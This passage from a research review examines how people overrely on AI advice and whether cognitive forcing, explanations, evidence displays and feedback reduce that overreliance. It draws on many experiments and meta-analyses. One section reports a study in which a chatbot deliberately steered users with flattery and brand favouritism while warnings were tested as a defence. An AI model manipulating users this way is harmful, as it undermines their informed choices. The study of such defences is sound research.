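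In the published breakdown of decisions, answering first raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 94.0% to 95.7% and with its wrong answers from 28% to 38%. Both differences were significant in the researchers' models. Overall accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.2%, but this increase was not significant.

Kokje and colleagues nevertheless present answering first as a way to reduce overreliance. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 84% of the time. The researchers also found less overreliance than with immediate advice once they excluded the pairs on which people had already made the AI's mistake. That comparison is unfair because it excludes people's own mistakes only in the answer-first condition. There, people's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's answer immediately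 would presumably have made about as many of these mistakes on their own.

The 26% may also explain why answering first did harm here. With immediate advice, people agreed with 28% of the AI's wrong answers, barely more than they would have reached alone, so showing the AI's answer beside the photographs misled hardly anyone. An explicit contradiction is harder to ignore, and it led people to give up a right answer in 16% of cases. People who had made the same mistake as the AI saw no message, so they had no reason to look again. The evidence comes from only nine pairs that the AI got wrong.

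Earlier comparisons were more favorable to answering first. Spillner and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first. In the other, answering first led to better performance than immediate advice with an explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues also found lower acceptance in their reanalysis, but accuracy was lower too. Physicians in the skin-condition experiment deferred to the AI less when they diagnosed first. Answering first seems to lower acceptance in some tasks and raise it in others.

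### Advice on request

Kokje and colleagues also tested the on-demand design. In their first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer was on the screen from the start, and for the other half, people could press a key to see it. They pressed the key for 27% of the pairs.

Converted to percentages, the fitted model's estimates for a typical participant and pair are that agreement with the AI's wrong answers fell from about 30% to 23%, and agreement with its right answers fell from 95.6% to 94.9%. The drop for wrong answers was not significant, and the drop for right answers barely was (p = .049). Because the AI was right so often, the small loss on right answers cancelled the larger gain on wrong ones, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

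The experiment did find a significant interaction (p = .014), meaning that the button affected accuracy differently depending on whether the AI was right. A general drop in agreement with the AI would also produce this result, so it doesn't show that the button helped people tell when the AI was right. In a task with two possible answers, someone who agrees with the AI less often will do worse when it is right and better when it is wrong, even if they can't tell the two cases apart.

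People who asked for the AI's answer followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask when they are unsure, and people who are unsure are less able to spot a mistake. Having to press a button to see the answer reduced overreliance mainly on the pairs where people did not press it.

In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the model found the two faces. They asked for the score on only 13% of the pairs, and on those pairs they followed the AI less often than people who always saw the score. The researchers conclude that scores on request reduced overreliance. But participants chose when to ask, and the researchers themselves think participants did so when they already doubted the AI. That doubt could explain why they both asked for the score and rejected the AI's answer.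 In the randomised comparison, accuracy did not differ significantly between scores on request and scores shown automatically, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Kokje and colleagues also cite a 2024 image-classification experiment by Papenkordt, in which asking for explanations was associated with greater reliance on the AI. This reduced underreliance but not overreliance. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) summarize a job-screening experiment they ran with explanations on request, in which no type of explanation significantly reduced overreliance.

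### Biased and manipulative advice

Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing designs in an experiment published in Scientific Reports in 2026. Their 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with help from a biased AI. According to *AI Watchdog*, none of the three designs reduced the effect of the AI's bias on people's decisions.

This is a harder test than the meal task, where a person who stopped to think could spot the AI's mistake from the photograph. A biased AI may rate one group of patients as slightly more dangerous in case after case. Each recommendation may look reasonable on its own, so thinking longer about it may not reveal the bias.

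*AI Watchdog* tested cognitive forcing as a defence against chatbots that steer people towards particular choices. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring certain brands. Some got no protection, some saw a warning when software detected manipulation, and some saw the warning and also had to write a response.

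| Protection | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning and written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning made a significant difference. With about 30 people in each group, the nine-point gap between the last two rows could easily be chance (p = .194), so the experiment does not show that forcing weakened the warning. But it gives designers no reason to add forcing. Two other groups learned about manipulative tactics beforehand, one with forcing and one without, and neither did significantly better than the group with no protection.

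### Questions that direct attention

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that told people what to think about, rather than just giving them a chance to think, as a delay or a button does. The 214 participants used an AI for writing tasks such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

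The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit and may have been counterproductive. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking users which they preferred could have picked the less effective one.

Ghosh and colleagues say the 2021 experiment made people consider why the AI might be wrong. None of its three reported forcing designs did that, so the new prompts are better seen as a different intervention than as a repeat. *AI Watchdog* cites a related 2023 result by Danry and colleagues, in which people judged the logic of statements better when an AI framed its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback.

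Specific questions could work for the same reason as the highlighted line in the maze studies, by pointing people to a place where a mistake would show. They could also make people more critical in general. Someone who has just listed the assumptions behind a plan may find fault with a good draft, so studies that report a fall in overreliance should also report how people judged good drafts.

### Evidence for and against each option

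In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes a more radical change. He credits cognitive forcing with making people consider the options for themselves, but objects that the explanations still concern only the AI's own choice, so a doctor who suspects a different disease gets no help in assessing it. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the system narrows the decision to a few plausible options and offers evidence for and against whichever ones the person wants to explore, without recommending any of them.

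Le and colleagues tested a version of this in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024). Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high on the basis of six features. For each option, the system calculated the weight of evidence, a statistic that compares how likely a fact is if the option is true with how likely it is if the option is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | option) / P(fact | not the option)]

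In an invented example, if a third bathroom is four times as common in high-priced houses as in others, it contributes log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of "high". A feature that is half as common in high-priced houses contributes about −0.7.

In two experiments, people who saw this evidence made more accurate decisions and overrelied less than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, though they underrelied slightly more. Since the evidence came without a recommendation, overreliance here presumably means choosing the option that the model wrongly favoured. In a third design, people saw the AI's explanation but not its recommendation, and they underrelied significantly more than people who saw the evidence for every option.

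Better discrimination would both raise accuracy and lower overreliance. Scepticism alone could do the same if the AI was wrong often enough, as the accuracy formula given earlier shows.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit in a preregistered experiment with 375 people. Each participant saw profiles of four real people from a German survey, each listing 20 characteristics such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median. The evidence for and against came from SHAP, the feature-weighting method, and appeared as bar charts and text.

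Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not). An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earned more and 0.64 if not, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the AI alone scored 0.178.

| Help from the AI | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
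|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The design in the last row is closest to Miller's proposal, because people chose which evidence to look at, and it had the worst score. Differences among the five groups were not significant (p = .154 after a correction for multiple tests). But by a rough calculation, the gap between the best and worst scores was about three standard errors. Comparing only the two extremes exaggerates the gap, but the results still count against the design more than "no significant difference" suggests.

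The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence by default and compared their design with a recommendation plus explanation. The closest comparison in Kornowicz's experiment is between the third and fourth rows, where evidence alone did slightly better, by about one standard error, than evidence with the AI's probability. His experiment also measured the quality of people's estimates, not how often they followed wrong advice, so it doesn't contradict the finding on overreliance. It does show that removing a good recommendation can make estimates worse, since the simplest display, the AI's probability alone, had the best average score.

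### Whether people read what they ask for

Cognitive forcing relies on people examining the explanation once they have to pause or click. Kornowicz recorded the clicks of the 91 people whose evidence was behind buttons. Only 57 opened both sides for all four estimates, although answering perfectly would have earned them a £6 bonus. Most people who opened both sides opened the second within a few seconds of the first, so they can hardly have studied the first.

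Their descriptions of how they decided don't suggest deeper thought either. People who worked alone mentioned an average of 3.1 of the characteristics they were shown, such as the person's age or degree. People with evidence behind buttons mentioned 1.6. Some of that difference may be because the second group could also write about the AI, but it fits Kornowicz's suggestion that people handed part of the thinking to the AI.

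Extra time is also a poor sign of scrutiny. In the dropout-prediction experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 minutes for the others, but they accepted more wrong predictions.

### The record on need for cognition

*To Trust or to Think* reported that cognitive forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition, but it did not test whether the benefit differed between high and low scorers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a paper on tailoring an AI's help to each user, nevertheless gives this finding as one reason to tailor help to need for cognition. It also points to a study in which high scorers gained more from seeing explanations without recommendations.

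Two later studies of forcing also suggest that people who score high on need for cognition benefit more. *AI Watchdog* reports that in the psychiatric experiment, forcing failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. But the experiment found no reduction in bias from forcing, so it only weakly supports the claim that high scorers benefit. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that high scorers benefited more from explanations, but this finding concerns explanations in general as much as the partial ones designed to force thought.

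Other results show no such advantage. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people with a high and a low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental load. In their job-screening experiment, people with a high need for cognition overrelied on the AI as much as those with a low need, and explanations on request did not help them more. Ghosh and colleagues found that traits such as need for cognition affected how likely people were to revise their judgement of the AI's work, but overreliance depended mainly on which questions they had to answer.

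Cau and Spano then combined data from their loan and job-screening experiments, looking only at cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. They compared feature-based explanations of the individual case with rules or summaries of how the model works in general. The case-specific explanations lowered overreliance from 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to 24% among people with a high need for cognition.

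Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engage more deeply with an explanation and end up rationalising the AI's mistake. If that is right, forcing could backfire with the people it was supposed to help most, because they would think harder about a one-sided case for a wrong answer.

This evidence is too weak to rely on. It comes from 133 decisions, and the interaction between explanation type and need for cognition was barely significant (p = .041). The 146 people in the loan experiment each saw two cases of this kind, so that experiment alone should have produced 292 decisions. A label in the results table suggests that the analysis left out people with middling scores, although the method section describes a split at the median. The percentages also differ from those implied by the regression table for job screening (81% and 62% for low scorers, 67% and 80% for high scorers).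 Both sets show the same reversal, but at very different levels of overreliance.

Everyone in this analysis saw some kind of explanation, so it can't show whether explanations help low scorers and harm high scorers compared with having none. It also reuses the loan data, so it is not independent of the earlier finding of no difference. That finding was about average accuracy across all cases, which could easily hide a reversal on a small subset of the AI's mistakes.

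Most of these studies were too small to test whether the effect of cognitive forcing varies with people's scores on a personality questionnaire. The difference in an effect between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so a study needs four times as many participants to measure it as precisely. An experiment like the one in 2021 would therefore need about 800 participants. Until somebody runs one, designers have no good reason to choose different forms of forcing for people with different scores.

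### Better judgement or lower acceptance

The original and three of these comparisons allow at least a rough estimate of how forcing changed acceptance of both right and wrong advice. In each cell, the first figure is for people who saw the advice immediately and the second for those who went through the forcing step.

| Task and forcing step | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
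|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, three designs combined (2021) | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| Student dropout, answering first | 82% → 82% | 45% → 56% | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| Faces, answering first | 94.0% → 95.7% | 28% → 38% | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| Faces, advice on request | 95.6% → 94.9% | 30% → 23% | 2.2 → 2.4 |

None of the researchers tested changes in d′, and the figures for student dropout are especially rough. The later changes in discrimination are small and go in both directions, so the table gives little evidence that a pause or an extra click makes people better judges of advice. Changes in willingness to accept advice are easier to see, but they also go in both directions.

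Researchers have tested answering first more than any other form of cognitive forcing, but they have not repeatedly found that it reduces overreliance. Giving advice only on request has at most modestly reduced how often people accept it. The evidence for waiting comes only from the pooled result from 2021 and Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, in which a 10-second pause reduced overreliance among people who already trusted the AI highly.

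The more consistent successes involve changing what people see or think about. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in two different tasks, though one team ran both experiments and full explanations worked better. Questions about assumptions worked in one experiment. Evidence for and against each option worked in two experiments by the same team but did not improve decisions in an independent one. If these designs help by making mistakes easier to find, they should raise d′ and not just lower acceptance, and they should do little when the AI's mistakes aren't visible. A study could test both predictions by giving people the same prompts for two sets of wrong recommendations, one with errors that a careful reader can see and one with errors that they can't.

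## Pooled results and the effect of study design

Many of these experiments had too few participants to detect a change of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis combines many studies to get a more precise estimate. Because the studies use different tasks and scales, it first converts each result to a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is a gap of one point. The meta-analysis then averages these differences, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

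Three meta-analyses cover experiments with AI explanations. In the two that isolate the effect of explanations, people were clearly more accurate with explained advice than with no advice, but hardly more accurate than with unexplained advice. None of the three pools how often people accept wrong advice, so they can't settle the 2021 claim.

### What the meta-analyses pooled

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) is the earliest pooled analysis. It includes experiments on classification tasks that reported average accuracy and gave each participant only one kind of help. Nine of the 393 articles found in the search met these criteria and reported enough detail. Six of the nine compared advice with an explanation to advice without one, in 11 comparisons with 999 participants.

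Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment is among the nine articles but not among the 11 comparisons. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, so by their definition the experiment had no group without explanations. For the same reason, two of the 11 comparisons test confidence scores rather than explanations. These two carry a fifth of the total weight, but leaving them out would barely change the average.

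Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked whether people and AI together do better than either does alone. Their preregistered analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, but it did not need a group that saw AI advice without an explanation.

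*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) bears most directly on explanations. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study had a comparison group, gave each participant only one kind of help, scored decisions as right or wrong, and showed explanations while people were deciding. The comparison of explained advice with no advice includes 4,589 participants, and the comparison with unexplained advice includes 7,706.

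| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice vs no AI | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained vs unexplained advice | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI vs people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI vs the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
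| Haag | Explained advice vs no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Explained vs unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With a standard deviation of 10 points, which is typical of these tasks, the last row means that explanations raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

These intervals describe the average effect, and effects in individual studies vary much more. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a range that includes both serious harm and substantial benefit.

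### What explains the differences between studies

The gain from explanations may be even smaller than one point. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a medical research checklist that covers problems such as unclear randomisation and dropping participants after assigning them to groups. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = .06).

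This trend is less certain than it appears. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, and the published interval and p-value for the middle group contradict each other. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version with 14 papers, found no steady rise across the risk groups. The middle group had the lowest estimate (−0.02), and only the high-risk group had a clearly higher one (0.38). The standard for "low risk" was also lenient, since a study could meet it without a preregistered plan.

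Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = .49). The estimates were 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Feature-based explanations had the lowest estimate of the three in the 2024 version, so the ranking means little. The categories are also broad. Examples that reveal the AI's past mistakes seem to work very differently from examples that only resemble the current case, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

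In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, the most important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
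|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations and suggest that researchers put less emphasis on them. This advice goes further than the evidence, because the analysis compares experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, but they had too few studies to test this.

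### Why pooled accuracy cannot settle the claim

The accuracy formula given earlier implies that very different changes in behaviour can produce the same gain in accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and explanations raise accuracy by one point. People might be accepting wrong recommendations 5 points less often and right ones just as often as before. Or they might be accepting wrong ones 10 points more often and right ones 3.75 points more often. The first change would contradict the 2021 claim and the second would confirm it.

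In some experiments, explanations have probably increased both accuracy and overreliance. The largest accuracy gain among Schemmer and colleagues' 11 comparisons comes from an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people chose insulin doses with an AI's help. Explanations also made those people agree with the AI significantly more often, counting right and wrong advice together. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. That would count as a success in a meta-analysis of accuracy, although people overrode slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes.

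Testing the claim would require a meta-analysis that pools changes in acceptance of right advice separately from changes in acceptance of wrong advice. No such meta-analysis was found, though one may exist. Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review of reliance studies catalogued the measures but did not pool the results. Because those measures are incompatible, a meta-analyst would need the individual decisions from each experiment to recalculate the results under one definition.

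### Feedback on the AI's mistakes

The average experiment may also give people little chance to learn when to trust an explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study had one session with about 30 items (the median) and no practice, and never told participants whether they were right. Only 10 papers included a condition with such feedback.

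When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination of person and AI tended to beat the better of the two alone (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

The evidence for this is correlational, as they acknowledge, because none of the 74 papers randomly varied feedback. The result for explanations with feedback also rests on only 24 effect sizes. The 2021 experiment appears to meet the inclusion rules, gave feedback after every item and had 11 groups with explanations. If it is in the dataset, it could account for almost half of the 24. In that experiment, people who had the AI's help outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people, whether or not they saw explanations.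 Explanations can therefore accompany good results without causing them.

### Long series of tasks

People who judge dozens of items in a row, as many participants did in 2021, may get tired and stop checking. In 2023, Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether such long series cause overreliance. (Some of the same researchers later ran the experiment on easy and hard biographies.)

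In one study, researchers asked 47 people to work out the professions of 50 people from short biographies. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In both groups, some participants saw the AI's answer with highlighted words and others saw only the answer. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong recommendation, and the order was random, so the researchers could track overreliance over time.

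Overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last in three of the four groups, and people spent less and less time on each biography. Average overreliance did not differ significantly between ten short sessions and one long one (p = .21), and one analysis found more of it with short sessions. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so ten short ones may have been just as tiresome as one long one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that people may come to trust an AI more over time, whatever the schedule.

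Overreliance rose in every group except the one with short sessions and no explanations. This could mean that explanations make people complacent even before they get tired, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only about 12 people, so each point on the trend line comes from about 12 decisions, and the analysis treats the ten points as independent although the same people produced all of them. Across the whole experiment, explanations had no significant effect on overreliance (p = .48).

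Fatigue could explain the 2021 pattern only if it affected people with and without explanations differently, because both groups worked through equally long series of items. Kim and colleagues' preregistered experiment asked each person only eight questions, and it also found that people accepted both right and wrong answers more often with explanations.

### Simulated mistakes, online workers and pay

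A researcher who simulates an AI chooses how often it is wrong and what its mistakes look like, and these choices can determine the study's result. A highlighted route that runs through a wall is much easier to catch than a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Real systems make mistakes that no researcher has arranged, often on cases that people also find hard.

The AI's error rate in these experiments is mostly between 15% and 50%, because a very accurate AI makes too few mistakes to study. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, someone judging 50 items would see about one wrong recommendation. Frequent mistakes may make participants warier than they would be in real use, at least if they get feedback. An experiment that varied both the error rate and the explanations could show whether the error rate changes the effect of explanations.

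Some items give participants no fair chance of catching a mistake. Hullman and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, argue that researchers draw conclusions about people that are too pessimistic from experiments in which even an ideal decision-maker could not have identified the right answer. The hard biographies discussed earlier may be an example.

The choice of participants is another limitation. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers that tested explanations on people. In 152 of them, all the participants were lay users, typically recruited through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Of these 152, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, which can affect how people respond to explanations.

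Online workers can earn more per hour by finishing quickly. Only some studies reward accuracy, and the rewards are often tiny. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance, so low pay probably raises overreliance with and without explanations. Low pay may also hide the benefits of a good explanation, since someone in a hurry won't read it. Testing professionals does not fully solve this problem, because they have less at stake in a study than in their real work.

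### Sample sizes

Peters and Carman found that 194 of the 220 papers (88%) gave no reason for their sample size. Even among the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 did not report a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples.

Two thirds of the papers also drew conclusions about people or users in general. Peters and Carman call many of these overgeneralisations, because papers with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples than papers with narrow ones. That difference was close to significant (p = .061), and became significant when they excluded papers that had not yet been peer reviewed (p = .027). Their coding was also strict, since they classed a paper as broad if it made a single broad claim anywhere in its main sections. The finding about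 sample sizes is more secure.

An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the standardised difference of 0.09 that Haag estimates. With 100 per group, as in the 2021 experiment, the difference would have to be about 0.4 to have the same chance of being detected. Most experiments in this literature were too small to reliably detect an average-sized effect of explanations on accuracy, so their null results provide little evidence about whether a small effect exists.

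More participants would solve only part of the problem, because most of these experiments also had few wrong recommendations. This weakness carries over to meta-analyses. Vaccaro and colleagues note that they weighted each result by how much it varied between participants, regardless of whether the study used 15 images or 500.

### Separating how often from which ones

The reanalysis of the 2021 admission questions in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* found that people lost little by accepting too many recommendations and a lot by accepting the wrong ones. The method considers the items on which the person and the AI would give different answers, and treats each as a choice between the two. The person's reliance level is the share of these items on which they go with the AI. The method then compares four scores:

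- **Baseline (R₀):** the score from always using one's own answer or always using the AI's, whichever is better.
- **Actual score (B):** what the person achieved.
- **Constrained ideal (Rᵐ):** the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does, but on the best items.
- **Ideal (R):** the best possible score for someone who is free to choose how often to follow the AI.

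Two losses follow from these scores:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

Suppose a person and an AI would each get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. They agree on 60, and 50 of those shared answers are right. They disagree on the other 40, where each is right on 20. The available information divides these 40 into two groups of 20. The AI has an 80% chance of being right on each question in the first group and a 20% chance in the second. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI only in the first group. The person follows it on 15 questions in the first group and 7 in the second.

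| | Disagreements on which they follow the AI | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None or all 40 | 70 |
| Actual person | 22 | 74.8 |
| Constrained ideal | 22 | 80.8 |
| Ideal | 20 | 82 |

Combining the person's judgment with the AI's could add 12 right answers, and the person gains 4.8 of them. The person loses 1.2 of the 12 by following the AI slightly too often (a reliance loss of 10%) and another 6 by following it on the wrong items (a discrimination loss of 50%).

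By the stricter measure described at the start, this person's overreliance is 43%. Following the AI less often across the board would still lower their score, because the AI is right on 61% of the disagreements where they follow it. They need help telling which disagreements the AI is right about.

In this framework, an explanation can't improve the ideal score, because the AI derives it from the same input and recommendation that the ideal decision-maker already has. It can only help real people use that information better. This reasoning fits highlighted words better than explanations by language models, which can contain facts that the reader didn't have.

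The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of succeeding. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering people's own answers. Therefore, no explanation could have made people and the AI together much better than the AI alone.

The method requires data on what each person would have answered without the AI, which the 2021 experiment did not record.

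### Direct replication and access to data

No direct replication of the 2021 experiment has turned up, though one may exist. Cohen and colleagues came closest, with a small study that reused the experiment's expert-written explanations. Other researchers have reanalysed the original data. A reanalysis can correct or deepen the interpretation, but it covers the same people and the same 23 wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether the result would happen again.

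The original teams ran the few close repeats in this literature, such as those of the hard-maze and apartment experiments. Such repeats guard against chance findings, but not against problems with a team's materials or methods.

Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, argues that the field has ignored the lessons of psychology's replication crisis. He says that of the hundreds of papers he has read, fewer than 10% had data in an open repository and hardly any were preregistered. When he emailed researchers for data and materials, about 20% replied within a day and sent them, but most never answered. These figures are his estimates, not a systematic count.

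Other researchers have had similar trouble obtaining data. Haag excluded eight articles because they lacked a necessary statistic and their authors did not reply to emails, and Berger and colleagues also note a shortage of public datasets. But Bansal and colleagues, whose study is at the centre of this debate, released their data, which made the later reanalyses possible. Kim and colleagues, Kornowicz, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues all preregistered their experiments.

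Collins doubts that anyone will replicate most of these studies, because many depend on custom models and interfaces that would be expensive to rebuild. The 2021 experiment should be easier to replicate than most, because all participants in a task saw the same items with the same recommendations. A new team would need the text and highlights from each screen but not a working classifier.

A repeat of the review tasks would need to be larger than the original. If participants' rates of overreliance have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, detecting a five-point increase with 80% power would take about 250 people per group, compared with about 100 in 2021. It would also need to show different reviews to different participants, so that the result did not again depend on just eight wrong recommendations.
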